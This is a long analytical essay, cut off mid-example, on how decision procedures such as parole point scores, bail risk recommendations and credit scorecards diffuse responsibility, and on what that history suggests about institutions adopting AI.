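# Do older decision procedures predict where AI weakens responsibility?

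## How a procedure can leave nobody responsible

A decision procedure is a fixed set of steps that an institution follows to decide, from its records about a person, how to act towards that person. Parole boards, lenders, welfare offices, insurers and armies used procedures such as point scores, lists and rulebooks long before they had artificial intelligence (AI), and many now use AI systems at the same stages of their work. People have complained about both the older procedures and the AI systems that when a decision turns out badly wrong, nobody seems to have made it. If the causes are the same, the history of the older procedures should show where AI will weaken responsibility, and perhaps which remedies work.

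In April 1999 a KLM flight from Beijing landed at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport carrying 440 ground squirrels without import papers. Staff could not forward the animals to the customer in Athens or send them back. The Dutch agriculture department ordered their destruction, and airport workers threw them into an industrial shredder designed for newborn chicks. Dan Davies, a former banking regulator, tells the story in his book *The Unaccountability Machine*, which the essay *Accountability Sinks* quotes at length. KLM's management later called the order unethical but said the employees had acted "formally correctly" in obeying it. As far as Davies could reconstruct the reasoning, officials had assumed that they would rarely destroy living animals and that the threat would mostly make shippers careful about paperwork.

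### Four senses of responsibility

The question of who was responsible for the squirrels has several answers because "responsible" has several meanings. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished role, causal, liability and capacity responsibility. *Hart on Responsibility* recounts that he introduced them with a story about a drunken sea captain. The captain is responsible for the ship because of his post (role), he loses it through drink (causal), and the courts hold him liable (liability). Capacity means being of sound enough mind to answer for one's conduct, which is seldom in dispute when officials follow a rulebook. For institutional decisions, it is more useful to leave capacity aside and split liability in two. That gives four senses: causing an outcome, holding the role that covers it, deserving blame for it, and owing compensation for it.

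In Hart's tale one man is responsible in all four senses, but at Schiphol responsibility was divided. The workers at the shredder caused the deaths, while the department held the role responsibility. Blame is harder to assign, because the workers had an order and the officials behind it seem to have been applying a policy that nobody had thought through for a case like this. A company can also compensate a customer without anyone having done wrong, so payment doesn't settle who is responsible in the other three senses.

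Comparing procedures requires a narrower definition of responsibility. Working Library's *Accountability sinks* quotes Davies's "fundamental law of accountability", which says that people can be accountable for a decision exactly to the extent that they can change it. The note also borrows the safety writer Sidney Dekker's idea that an account is a story someone tells about how the decision came to look right. Combining these ideas with a penalty for error, this report treats a person or body as responsible for a decision if they must explain it, can change it, and bear consequences if it was wrong. By this definition, a press officer who explains a decision she cannot change is not responsible for it.

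### The seven stages of a decision pipeline

The decision pipeline is the series of seven stages between a stored record and an action on a person. Responsibility can be lost at each stage.

1. Record. Somebody writes down a fact about a person, often for an unrelated purpose. The clerk answers for copying it correctly, and not for what another office does with it ten years later.

2. Score or category. A formula turns the record into a number or a label. The formula may belong to a rules-based system, which is software that applies conditions written by people, or to a learned system, whose behaviour comes from training on data. Often the result is an actuarial score, a number that predicts a person's behaviour from how people with similar recorded traits behaved. Its makers can vouch for the averages. Nobody vouches for the individual.

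3. Cut-off. This is the score at which the recommended treatment changes. Where to put it is a policy choice (how many good borrowers is a bank willing to turn away?), but it can pass for part of the arithmetic. Managers may assume that the statisticians chose it, and the statisticians that the managers did.

4. Recommendation. An office or a program puts forward an action. Since this is only advice, the adviser can say that someone else decided.

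5. Approval. A person with authority signs, and can say that the assessment was already complete. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence shows it to be wrong, belongs here, as does the moral crumple zone, Madeleine Elish's term for a human with little real control who takes the blame when an automated system fails.

6. Notice and appeal. The person learns of the decision and the reasons for it, and tries to reach someone who can reverse it. Responsibility disappears if the letter gives no reasons, or if the staff who answer can only repeat the result.

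7. Later investigation. A court, an auditor or an inquiry works out what happened. It may conclude that "the system" failed and stop there.

A single defect can affect several stages of a procedure. *Accountability Sinks* describes a credit company whose cards had room for only 24 characters. When employees pointed out that some applicants had longer names, the business team decided to reject those applications instead of changing the card, because there were so few of them. The fault was in the format of the record, but it did its harm at the notice and appeal stages, because the company never told the applicants why it had refused them.

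The only safeguard at Schiphol was at the approval stage, where the workers might have refused. Davies thinks this was never a real safeguard. He doubts that anyone had told the workers to question instructions on ethical grounds, and he finds it implausible that people who follow orders 99 times in a hundred will act on their own judgement the hundredth time.

The inquiry into the attacks of 11 September 2001 is an example of responsibility being lost at the investigation stage. The political theorist Dennis Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, points out that the commission's 567-page report did not judge any individual. The commission did this deliberately, and one of its co-chairs said afterwards that a list of bad actors would have "blown the commission apart". Thompson accepts the political reasoning but identifies a drawback. The report stated that "information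 was not shared" and "analysis was not pooled", so anyone who wanted to redesign the offices concerned could not learn from it who should have shared the information or pooled the analysis.

### Many hands and obedient officials

*Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (Thompson, 1980) argues that so many officials contribute in so many ways to what a modern state does that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. Thompson called this the problem of many hands. The usual responses are to blame whoever is at the top or to blame the organisation as a whole. Thompson thought that both distort the idea of responsibility. He preferred to ask whether each person's act or omission helped to cause the outcome, and whether that person acted in ignorance or under compulsion.

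Responsibility then depends largely on which excuses count. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, argues against the most familiar one, "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." This is often true in an office, because people there are replaceable. But if it excuses one official, it excuses all the others too, and nobody is responsible. He therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary for the result had no other sufficient act been present. He also limits ignorance as an excuse. An executive need not have foreseen the particular blunder, only that blunders of that kind were probable. Finally, he advises describing the outcome narrowly. Perhaps nobody in particular caused the environmental harm of the 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill, but one can look for the people who skipped the usual precautions in drilling the well.

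Some harm remains that exceeds the sum of everyone's faults, and Thompson stops trying to divide the past blame for it. Instead, he would appoint named overseers to monitor and change the organisation's structure, so that next time it will be clear who failed. He notes the irony that this involves even more people.

*Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands*, a book by Ibo van de Poel and his co-authors discussed in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, reserves the term "problem of many hands" for cases in which one can reasonably hold the collective morally responsible but none of its members. *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (Braham and van Hees, 2009) argues that theorists declare such gaps too quickly. Related work by the same pair distinguishes a void, where no individual is responsible, from fragmentation, where different people are responsible for different features of the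 outcome. On Davies's telling, Schiphol was closer to fragmentation, though it looks like a void. Somebody set a policy with no way to return the animals, somebody issued the order and somebody obeyed it. Fragmentation is easier to repair than a void, since one can ask which fragment lacked an owner.

The sociologist Max Weber had explained decades earlier why the people in the middle obey. *Bureaucracy* (Weber, 1921) describes offices with fixed duties, written files, general rules and a hierarchy in which higher offices supervise lower ones. Weber thought this system works better the more completely it removes love, hatred and other personal feelings from official business. Obedience is a matter of honour for the civil servant. According to Weber, in *Politics as a Vocation*, a good civil servant who has objected to an order and failed to change it carries it out as if he agreed with it,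 whereas a political leader bears a personal responsibility that he cannot pass on.

So in Weber's scheme responsibility moves upward, to someone who must answer for it in public. The scheme depends on that person knowing the facts, and Weber saw that he often did not. The specialists in a Prussian ministry knew far more than the minister about its technical problems, and the head of a division had more power than he did in routine business. The minister then has to answer for work he does not understand, in place of the specialists who do. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (Schmitz and Bryson, 2025) describes the official's side of the bargain, in which he gives up discretion and in return carries little or no blame as long as he complies.

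The political philosopher Hannah Arendt considered bureaucracy from the viewpoint of people outside it. In a passage on violence printed in The New York Review of Books, she wrote that a fully developed bureaucracy leaves people with nobody to argue with or present grievances to. She called this rule by Nobody and insisted that it is still rule, "a tyranny without a tyrant". The Hannah Arendt Center's *The Bureaucratic Danger in Academia* (2022) explains the phrase as thousands of people simply doing their assigned duties, with no one ultimately responsible. Weber's model of bureaucracy includes a regulated right to appeal from a lower office to a higher one, whereas Arendt described a bureaucracy in which appeals achieve nothing.

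### Numbers that officials can defend

Weber and Arendt do not explain why an institution would choose a number over a trained person's judgement. The historian Theodore Porter argued in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that officials adopt numbers because they are easier to defend. *Testing bibliometric indicators by their prediction of scientists promotions* (2008) quotes his line that "quantification is a way of making decisions without seeming to decide." Professions keep their discretion if the public trusts them but have to show their working if they are under suspicion. Surfing Complexity's *Book review* (2024) retells how British actuaries resisted a fixed formula for judging whether an insurer was sound, warning a nineteenth-century parliamentary committee that uniform rules might yield "uniform errors". American accountants also argued for judgement in the 1920s and 1930s and largely lost.

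Porter (1996), in *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity*, describes the history of one cut-off. From 1936, American law required the Army Corps of Engineers to find that a flood-control project's benefits exceeded its costs before anyone could authorise construction. Railways and electricity companies, which disliked public canals and dams, attacked the Corps's figures. A rival agency, the Bureau of Reclamation, calculated benefits and costs differently. When both agencies wanted to build the same dam on the Kings River in California, their methods gave contradictory answers, and the dispute lasted more than a decade. The decisions still depended on judgement, but it was now in the interest rates and freight forecasts, where it was harder to see.

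Porter's cases show why weak or embattled agencies adopt numbers. They do not show that the numbers made decisions worse, and a figure chosen because it is easy to defend may also be right. Still, his argument implies that offices whose discretion is under attack should be the most eager to buy AI scoring systems, almost regardless of how well the systems predict.

### Accountability sinks, and what is good about them

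Davies gave the name "accountability sink" to an arrangement in which a rule or system decides and the person harmed can reach nobody able to change the result. A Working Library quotes his condition that a sink "has to break a link", meaning that what the affected person says must not affect how the system operates. His standard example is an airline gate attendant who tells a passenger that she has lost her seat. The attendant can't change the decision, and company policy keeps the passenger from anyone who can. She has to respond to a corporate decision as if she were talking to the person who made it.

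This condition distinguishes accountability sinks from the problem of many hands. A decision isn't an accountability sink if a complaint can reverse it, even if forty people contributed to it. But a decision made by one identifiable executive can be a sink if nobody harmed by it can reach her.

Davies set out to write a book against procedures that leave nobody responsible, but changed his mind. In a 2025 Salon interview, *Why the world stopped making sense*, he recalls concluding after about a year that no modern economy can run on individuals personally making and answering for every decision, and that people in a courtroom want the judge to follow a written policy rather than her own caprice. There are good reasons for this view, since the alternative to general rules has historically been favour. Weber recalled that the winners of American presidential elections once replaced hundreds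 of thousands of officials, down to the mail carrier, with their own supporters. Porter argues that without fixed tax rules everyone would plead special hardship, assessments would vary from place to place, and taxpayers would soon suspect the authorities of abusing their power. In a Triple Canopy interview, *The Greatest Number*, he adds that officials with discretion may respond to the suffering of people near to them, which is especially bad for those whom others see as different.

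Limiting personal blame also protects honest staff and can make everyone safer. In 1991 a controller at Los Angeles airport cleared a jet to land on a runway where a commuter plane was waiting, and 35 people died. *Accountability Sinks* recounts how she told her supervisor what she believed she had done. She might have kept quiet if she had feared dismissal. Nobody punished her, and investigators could focus on the broken radar, poor visibility and distracting duties that would have led any controller to make the same mistake.

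Rules can also be inspected. The railways could make the Corps of Engineers explain its sampling and interest rates because the Corps had relied on figures. An engineer's hunch would have given them much less to challenge. But the railways had money and a hearing in Congress. A refused loan applicant has neither, so a rule that could be inspected may go unexamined for years.

All of this is compatible with the complaint, since a rule that prevents favouritism can also shut out the person it has wronged. Davies himself told Salon that the broken feedback link needs rebuilding more than accountability as such. Schmitz and Bryson apply the point to AI and argue that "ethics sinks" come from how the technology and the institution around it are designed, and are not an inevitable result of adopting AI. Their argument is conceptual and doesn't test any actual system, and some philosophers hold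 that learned systems open a responsibility gap that no such design can close.

### When an old case predicts a new failure

An older procedure predicts an AI failure if responsibility disappears at the same stage and for the same reason. Suppose a benefits clerk in 1985 approved every flagged case because she had two minutes for each, and a clerk today approves them because the software doesn't show any grounds he could check. Both fail at approval, and families lose their money either way. But more time would have helped the first clerk and would do little for the second. A repair has to address the reason for a failure, so knowing only that two failures cause similar harm at the same stage is little help in choosing one.

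The test is easy to abuse by describing the reason loosely, because "people trusted the system" fits almost any case, old or new. Thompson's advice that a match between outcomes is stronger evidence when they are described narrowly also applies to reasons.

The main weakness of this test is that its evidence comes mostly from scandals. Courts, auditors and journalists write about procedures that went wrong, but rarely about ones that worked, such as a lending rule that treated people decently for thirty years. We can therefore find a weak appeal stage in many scandals without knowing how many other procedures had an equally weak one and did little damage. The test can help us decide where to look in an AI system, but not how likely the failure is. Harms that nobody investigated are also missing from the record, which creates a smaller distortion in the opposite direction by making later investigation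 look more dependable than it was. The best correction is to look for cases where an institution changed one safeguard and someone counted the results before and after.

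## Scoring offenders for parole and bail

Offender scoring offers one of the few cases of this kind. In June 2011 Kentucky added a recommendation to a bail procedure that already had a risk score, and an economist later measured how judges' decisions changed. The score was a list of points added up by hand, a method that a Chicago sociologist had devised for parole boards in 1928. Parole is conditional release from prison before a sentence ends, and bail is the set of conditions on which an arrested person may await trial at home. In both, an official has to guess what someone will do once free, and the public mostly hears about the wrong guesses.

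### One point per favourable factor

Illinois turned to prediction after a parole scandal. In 1926 escaping prisoners murdered a deputy warden, and police searching his office found letters showing that he and other officials had been selling parole for cash and political favours. Stevenson and Cox (2026) recount in *Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice* how the governor then appointed a commission of independent experts to limit the damage from the scandal. One of them was Ernest Burgess, a sociologist who sat in on a colleague's course to improve his statistics. The episode fits Porter's account of why agencies under suspicion turn to numbers.

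Burgess sorted the records of 3,000 men paroled from three Illinois prisons by 21 factors, including type of offence, work record and nationality. For each factor, he calculated each subgroup's rate of parole violation. A man earned one point for every factor on which his subgroup had a lower violation rate than the average for his prison. *Prediction Methods and Parole* (Vold, 1931) reproduces the figures for work record at Joliet prison, where 28.4 percent of all parolees had violated parole. The rate was 44.4 percent for men who had never worked, 30.3 percent for casual workers, 24.3 percent for irregular workers and 12.2 percent for regular workers.

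Suppose a Joliet prisoner had worked irregularly. Irregular workers violated parole at a rate below 28.4 percent, so he gets a point. If he also gets a point on nine of the other twenty factors, his score is 10. Of the 88 men in Burgess's sample with that score, 34.1 percent had violated parole. If a clerk had recorded him as a casual worker instead, he would have scored 9, and 43.9 percent of the men with that score had violated parole. Steady work would have earned him no more points than irregular work, although steady workers violated parole half as often.

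The table, which Schuessler (1955) reprints in full in *Parole Prediction*, separated men very well at the extremes. Of the men with 16 to 21 points, 1.5 percent violated parole, compared with 76 percent of those with 2 to 4 points. But these two groups held only 93 of the 1,000 Joliet men. In the largest group, of 287 men, 43.9 percent violated parole, so the score gave the board little help in predicting whether any one of them would.

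The scores also rested on some doubtful records. One factor was "social type", whose categories included hobo, drunkard, gangster and farm boy. Vold pointed out that the same man could fit several of these, so his label was partly a matter of chance, and that Burgess had not checked whether a second person would sort the files the same way. Nearly all the factors were fixed by the time of sentencing, so a prisoner could do almost nothing inside to improve his score except avoid punishment. Stevenson and Cox conclude that the score ranked men by a criminal tendency assumed to be permanent, and they connect this to the eugenics of the period. They concede that Burgess wrote little about biological causes of crime, but his motives don't affect their observation that nearly all the factors were set so early.

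Illinois began using the tables in 1933. Three years later Burgess (1936), in *Protecting the Public by Parole and by Parole Prediction*, told the American Prison Association that violations at one institution were running 24.4 percent below what the table predicted. He credited the board's careful selection and better supervision. Another researcher checked 1,108 men paroled in 1939 and 1940 and also found fewer violations than the table predicted, by about 13 percent on average. The decline appeared in every score group, and Schuessler took this as a sign that the table was out of date. Burgess had no comparison group, so his figures can't settle which explanation is right. If the table was out of date, the board was getting risk figures that were too high for almost everyone it considered.

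The sociologist Lloyd Ohlin showed that the board could keep the table up to date by correcting it every year with the results of parolees who had just finished their first year out. Yet according to Stevenson and Cox, the method stayed unchanged at two Illinois prisons until at least 1940, and at a third into the 1950s. Even an up-to-date table had limited predictive power. Across 22 published tables, the scores reduced prediction errors by an average of only 16 percent, compared with assuming that every man would do what most men did.

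Under Burgess's procedure, an actuary told the parole board that a man belonged to a group in which, say, 30 percent violated parole, but no score triggered a recommendation to release or refuse him. Burgess wanted members to "use their own best judgment", and he expected them to consider how strongly the community felt about the prisoner. He also complained that newspapers reported parole failures and never successes. So the members still made the decision and took the blame for it, with little in the prediction to cite in their defense.

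### From a prediction to a number of months

The federal parole board went further, testing written guidelines in one region from October 1972 and using them for all federal parole decisions by the end of 1973. *Federal Parole Guidelines* (Hoffman, 1975) describes how they used the Salient Factor Score for prediction. The score rated a prisoner's past on nine items for a total of 0 to 11 points, higher being better. Researchers chose the items from more than sixty candidates using data on 902 people released in 1970, then tested the score on 1,581 others. A favourable outcome meant two years without a return to prison for a parole violation or a new sentence of sixty days or more. In the test group, 91.2 percent of those with the best scores had a favourable outcome, but so did 55.4 percent of those in the lowest category, labelled "poor".

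The board then combined the score with the severity of the offence in a grid, and each cell gave a customary range of months to serve. A car thief with 9 to 11 points would normally serve 12 to 16 months, and an extortionist with 0 to 3 points would serve 55 to 65 months. The follow-up data could show that one group failed more often than another, but how many extra months that difference justified was a policy decision.

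The U.S. Parole Commission's *Paroling policy guidelines* (2013) use a revised prediction score of 0 to 10. For an ordinary robbery, the guideline range is 24 to 36 months for a prisoner with 8 points and 36 to 48 months for one with 7, so one point moves the range by a year. Examiners may override the score on clinical grounds, and may also go outside the range.

The parole board had to explain its decisions, which protected prisoners. According to Hoffman, anyone refused parole received a letter within fifteen working days giving the severity rating, the score item by item, the range, and the reason for any departure from it. One sample letter concerns a $10,000 forgery. The prisoner has 6 points and has served 12 months, the range is 16 to 20 months, and the board sets a review in six months. A prisoner could find a wrong item and contest it, and prisoners did take the guidelines to court.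 The board also reviewed the guidelines every six months. Because the board set the ranges, applied them and signed the letters, it was fully responsible for its decisions. It had to explain them, could change them, and could lose in court.

It is harder to tell whether individual examiners still exercised judgement. In the first half of 1975 the board decided 5,993 initial hearings and went outside the guidelines in 16.2 percent of them, slightly more often to shorten the time served than to lengthen it. That figure counts decisions forced by a legal minimum or maximum sentence as within the guidelines, so the rate of departure was probably higher when the board was free to choose. But the rate doesn't show whether examiners who followed the guidelines had considered the case and agreed or had only looked up the range in the table.

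Two newer tools dominate the American argument about scoring, and Albright (2025) summarises both in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*. The Public Safety Assessment, which more than 40 counties use before trial, adds up whole-number weights for nine risk factors. Its makers derived the weights from 750,000 records. The tool refines the arithmetic of Burgess's method, and a defence lawyer can redo the calculation on paper. Albright describes COMPAS as a black-box machine-learning model with hundreds of inputs, so a defendant can't check how it reached his score. The tools differ greatly in how they produce scores, but neither determines how many defendants a court should jail, because even a good score only ranks them by risk.

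### What Kentucky changed in June 2011

In 2018 police in Fayette County, Kentucky, arrested Keith White on drug, gun and traffic charges. The judge set bail at $7,500, which he could not pay, and he spent 83 days in jail before his trial. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) uses his case to show what is at stake when judges decide on bail, often within minutes. People can lose their jobs after even a few days in jail, and people in jail are more likely to plead guilty.

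Kentucky had scored defendants since 1976. From March 2011 to the middle of 2013, its court officers used twelve yes-or-no questions, and this time a higher score meant a higher risk. Suppose a woman was arrested for a misdemeanour. She had a verified job (0 points) but had moved to the area only eight months earlier (2). She also had another case pending (7), an old misdemeanour conviction (2) and a history of drug abuse (2), and nothing else on the list applied. Her total of 13 made her a moderate risk, because scores up to 5 counted as low, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. If the officer couldn't verify her job, she would get one more point and count as high risk.

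An officer phoned a judge within a day of the arrest and described the defendant and the alleged offence. The officer could mention the risk level but not the underlying score. On 8 June 2011, a law intended to reduce the jail population took effect. It recommended release without money bail, which Albright calls "lenient bail", for everyone at low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants and did not change the scoring formula. A judge could still require money bail but had to give a reason, which could be as brief as "flight risk".

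The same predictions are compatible with different cut-offs, and the legislature had set one far from existing practice. About 90 percent of cases were low or moderate risk, but judges had been granting lenient bail in only 32 percent. Albright calculates that a cut-off matching the judges' habits would have recommended leniency for scores below 4, whereas the law recommended it for scores below 14.

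### Separating the advice from the prediction

Normally a court receives a new score and a new recommendation together, so nobody can tell which one changed the decisions. Kentucky's judges already had the score when they began receiving the recommendation, so Albright could study the recommendation's effect separately. Albright did this in two ways, using about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013.

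Her first design, differences-in-differences, compares changes over time among low- and moderate-risk defendants, who gained a recommendation in June 2011, with changes among high-risk defendants, who did not. Anything else that made judges more lenient that summer, such as crowded jails, should have affected both groups. Lenient bail rose by 15 percentage points more in the group with the recommendation, from a base of 31 percent, an increase of about half. The two groups had followed parallel trends beforehand, but there were fewer than three months of earlier data to check this, because the state had changed its formula in March.

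The other design compares only defendants near the cut-off. Someone with 13 points poses almost the same risk as someone with 14, but after June 2011 the judge received a recommendation only for the person with 13. The rate of lenient bail was 12.7 percentage points higher just below the line than just above it. Some of that gap had other causes. Judges were also told that people just below the line were "moderate" rather than "high" risk, and people just above it more often had a felony conviction. Both differences existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting that earlier gap leaves 6.2 percentage points for the recommendation. Since only 16 percent of defendants with 14 points got lenient bail, that is an increase of about 40 percent.

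One complication is that the law also required officers to report the risk level, which they had previously been free to leave out, so some judges may have been hearing it for the first time. To estimate how often this happened, Albright looked at the line between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation doesn't, since both groups are recommended for release. Crossing that line made a difference of 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after it, which suggests that judges had already been using the levels in about 80 percent of cases. Correcting for the other 20 percent puts the effect of the recommendation alone at 4.6 to 6.2 points. Her main result, that recommendations raised lenient bail for marginal cases by 30 to 40 percent, comes from this estimate. The correction assumes that judges consulted the levels equally often at both lines, which seems reasonable but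 can't be confirmed from the court records.

The same law also required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences. That could have changed who came before the judges, so she dropped those offences from the sample.

### Cover for a mistake

Why would judges change their decisions if they had learned nothing new about the defendant? Albright offers a model in which a judge compares the damage to her own reputation from each choice. She sets money bail if

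chance of detention × cost of detaining someone < chance of misconduct × cost of a visible mistake

Misconduct here means a new arrest or a missed court date. If a judge releases a man and he is rearrested, people can see her mistake, but they can't see the mistake when she detains a man who would have behaved well.

Invented numbers can show how a recommendation works in the model. Suppose money bail would keep a defendant in jail half the time, and the judge bears a penalty of 2 when it does, so the left side is 1. He has a 15 percent chance of misconduct, and the penalty to her for a visible mistake is 10, so the right side is 1.5 and she sets money bail. Then the legislature recommends release. If he commits misconduct, she can say that she followed the state's advice, so the penalty for the mistake falls to 6. The right side falls to 0.9 and she releases him, though her estimate of his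 risk is still 15 percent.

The clearest evidence that recommendations did more than inform judges comes from people arrested for misdemeanours who scored zero on every item. Lenient bail for this group rose by 14 to 15 percentage points under the law, from a base of 66 percent, even though judges could see without an algorithm that these people were low risk. If recommendations worked only by informing judges, the law should have changed almost nothing, because the recommendation followed mechanically from a risk level that most judges already knew.

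However, the study doesn't measure liability. Court files don't record what a judge feared, so Albright infers the motive from the pattern of decisions. Other motives would produce a similar pattern. A judge might think it her duty to follow a legislature's advice, as Weber's good official would. She might find it easier to agree than to give a reason, even a two-word one. Or she might learn from the law how much risk the state was willing to accept, but nothing about the defendant. The direct evidence for cover is a handful of anecdotes, such as judges in New York who "routinely stated" that they released people only because the law forced them to. It would help to know whether the effect was larger for judges who faced a close election. The study firmly shows that advice can change decisions without changing the prediction, and cover is probably part of the reason.

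Seeking cover also differs from automation bias, which laboratory experiments usually study as excessive trust in a machine. A judge who wants cover may follow a score without trusting it. Showing her the score's error rate might correct misplaced trust, but it wouldn't remove her reason for following the advice.

In the McKay article, Albright says that after the law "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature". Legislators could change the cut-off, and voters could punish them for it, but the legislators knew nothing about the individual defendant. The judge did, and she could depart from the recommendation, but she had to give a reason only if she refused recommended leniency. The federal board's rule had been stricter, because it required written reasons for every refusal of parole, even those that followed the guidelines exactly.

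### How much judges went along

A recommendation may shift decisions but still leave most of them to the judge. Adding Albright's 15 percentage points to the earlier 31 percent suggests that about half of the defendants whom the law recommended for lenient bail still didn't get it.

Megan Stevenson, one of the two historians of Burgess's table, had earlier evaluated the Kentucky reform as a whole, without isolating the effect of the recommendation, in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018). She found that judges markedly changed the bail they set, but the number of people released rose only slightly, and the change in bail faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and pretrial crime also rose somewhat. The two studies are compatible because they measure different outcomes. Some people pay money bail and go home, so a judge who stops requiring it doesn't always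 free someone who would have stayed in jail. Albright's results are better evidence of how advice affects the person who receives it, though Stevenson's better show what the reform achieved.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied bail decisions in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023) to see whether judges override an algorithm in the right cases. They found that 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10 percent did better than the algorithm, apparently because they used relevant facts that it lacked. So a high override rate shows that judges are independent, but not that defendants are better off. An agency that wants human approval to work as a safeguard would need to know which of its approvers improve on the score, and few agencies know this.

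The same researchers found that after police arrested a local defendant for a violent crime, judges became harsher toward the next defendant, even though the cases were unrelated. Albright notes that this could also fit her model, since a notorious case makes it riskier for judges to appear lenient.

### Cover for severity

Kentucky's recommendation protected lenient judges, but the same mechanism can also work against leniency. An official who releases someone despite advice to detain takes a greater personal risk than if there had been no advice. After a man on low bail killed people in Wisconsin, critics attacked the Milwaukee district attorney partly because the bail had not matched the risk assessment. In a New Yorker article that Albright quotes, a school therapist raised the same worry, asking whether anyone would really release a person whom a tool had just rated as dangerous.

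The closest case to Kentucky in reverse comes from US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). Its officers use a risk tool to help decide whether to detain people during immigration proceedings, and at one point the tool stopped recommending release. David Hausman found in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (2024) that release rates then fell by 50 percent. This fits the idea that officers had been relying on the recommendation to shield them from blame. But Albright points out that ICE's predictions changed at the same time, so the fall can't be attributed to the missing recommendation alone.

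An older procedure gives cleaner support. American sentencing guidelines had judges consult a worksheet that produced a recommended sentence, and the person filling it in sometimes made an arithmetic mistake. In a 2012 study, Bushway, Owens and Piehl used these mistakes to compare otherwise similar cases. Albright reports that the mistaken recommendations, which had no statistical model behind them, still influenced the sentences judges imposed, whether they were too high or too low.

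Whoever writes the recommendation therefore influences thousands of decisions without signing any of them. In Kentucky the legislature did this by public statute, but an agency that edits its own software can do it without a vote and perhaps without an announcement. Disclosing the cut-off is thus more important than disclosing the formula, although most public argument about these tools has been about the formula.

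### Scores in use now

Offender scores are now common. A 2020 survey by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American advocacy group, found that every state used some kind of algorithm in its criminal justice system. In February 2026, federal regulations still counted the Salient Factor Score towards some prisoners' parole totals.

The West Virginia Parole Board's *Regular Case Parole Guidelines* (2024) show how one such score can be built on another. The form converts a prisoner's total on the LS/CMI, a commercial risk and needs assessment, into parole points. A total of 29 gives 3 points and a total of 30 gives 5. The form also gives 1 to 3 points for the severity of the offence. For sex offenders, the scorer uses the LS/CMI or a separate tool, Static-99, whichever gives the higher result. If a prisoner asks why he has 5 points instead of 3, the reason is a choice made in the conversion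 table, and the people who designed the LS/CMI may have had no part in it.

Albright's study is from 2025, but the advice it examines came from a twelve-question checklist that a clerk could complete by hand. There is good reason to expect the same effect from a learned system, including a language model that drafts bail recommendations. A judge can deflect blame onto advice however it was produced, and the accidental sentencing recommendations suggest that the advice need not be sound. A learned system may also make it harder to find out who chose the cut-off. Kentucky's was in a public statute, but a model trained on past decisions can learn one that nobody wrote down.

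Developers can shift responsibility back to the user. When researchers showed in 2019 that a widely used healthcare algorithm was racially biased, the company behind it replied that the algorithm's recommendation was "just one of many data elements" that doctors would consider. The Kentucky results make that a weak defence. Judges there also had many other facts and were free to ignore the advice, but it still changed their decisions.

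## Credit scoring and the duty to give reasons

A credit bureau can make the same defence as that healthcare company, since it supplies a score and a lender makes the decision. The lender can reply that the score came from the bureau. The United States responded by making lenders give specific reasons for refusing credit, and the European Union's highest court later ruled that a score can itself count as the decision. Credit is therefore a good test of whether a duty to explain gets wrong decisions corrected.

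### Who knows what about a refusal

American credit bureaus began in the late 1800s as lists of people who had not repaid local merchants. By 2012 the three national bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, each held files on more than 200 million adults. In *Key Dimensions and Processes in the U.S. Credit Reporting System* (2012), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, described how they worked. About 10,000 "furnishers", such as banks and debt collectors, sent in account records. The bureau matched each record to a person's file, which is hard when relatives share names and addresses. A lender considering an application bought the report, often with a score designed by a third company.

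A traditional scorecard works much like Burgess's parole table. As Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) explain in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, the scorecard's makers divide each characteristic into categories and compare how common each category is among people who defaulted and people who repaid. They then use a regression to adjust for the other characteristics. A stronger predictor counts for more than a weaker one, unlike in Burgess's table. The lender adds up each applicant's points and refuses those below its cut-off.

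The stages of this pipeline belong to different companies, so the one that can explain a refused applicant's score may not be able to reverse the refusal. In a German case, a lender turned down a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after the credit bureau SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held and told it to erase entries she thought were wrong. *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) records that SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets and said that its clients made the actual decisions. The lender could have reversed the refusal, but it could not have told her the factors and weights, because lenders generally don't have that information.

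### Two American duties

The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 gave Americans the right to see their credit files and dispute what was in them. If someone disputes an entry, the bureau generally has 30 days to investigate and must delete anything it can't verify. A lender that refuses credit because of a report must say so and name the bureau. A Senate committee, which the Federal Reserve and FTC later quoted, called this notice the Act's "primary tool" for discovering mistakes. But according to RegAlert, the notice must also state that the bureau did not make the decision and cannot give the specific reasons for it, which is the same answer SCHUFA gave.

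The 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act require a lender to give the "principal reasons" for a refusal or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) identify two purposes in the law's history. Congress expected that lenders would discriminate less if they had to explain their refusals, and it wanted applicants to learn where they fell short so that they could improve their records or correct errors.

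Regulation B, which puts the Act into practice, doesn't let a lender say only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The CFPB's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, adds that the reasons must describe factors the lender actually scored. If a lender rejects an applicant because of the age of her car, it must give "age of automobile" as a reason, even if that seems odd. The lender also can't just point to a credit report or repeat the factors that lowered her bureau score. But it doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her, so "length of residence" is enough.

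### Working out the reasons

The interpretation describes two acceptable ways to pick reasons from a scorecard. The lender can look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below people who only just passed, or furthest below all applicants. In an invented example, a lender has a cut-off of 180 and a woman scores 140.

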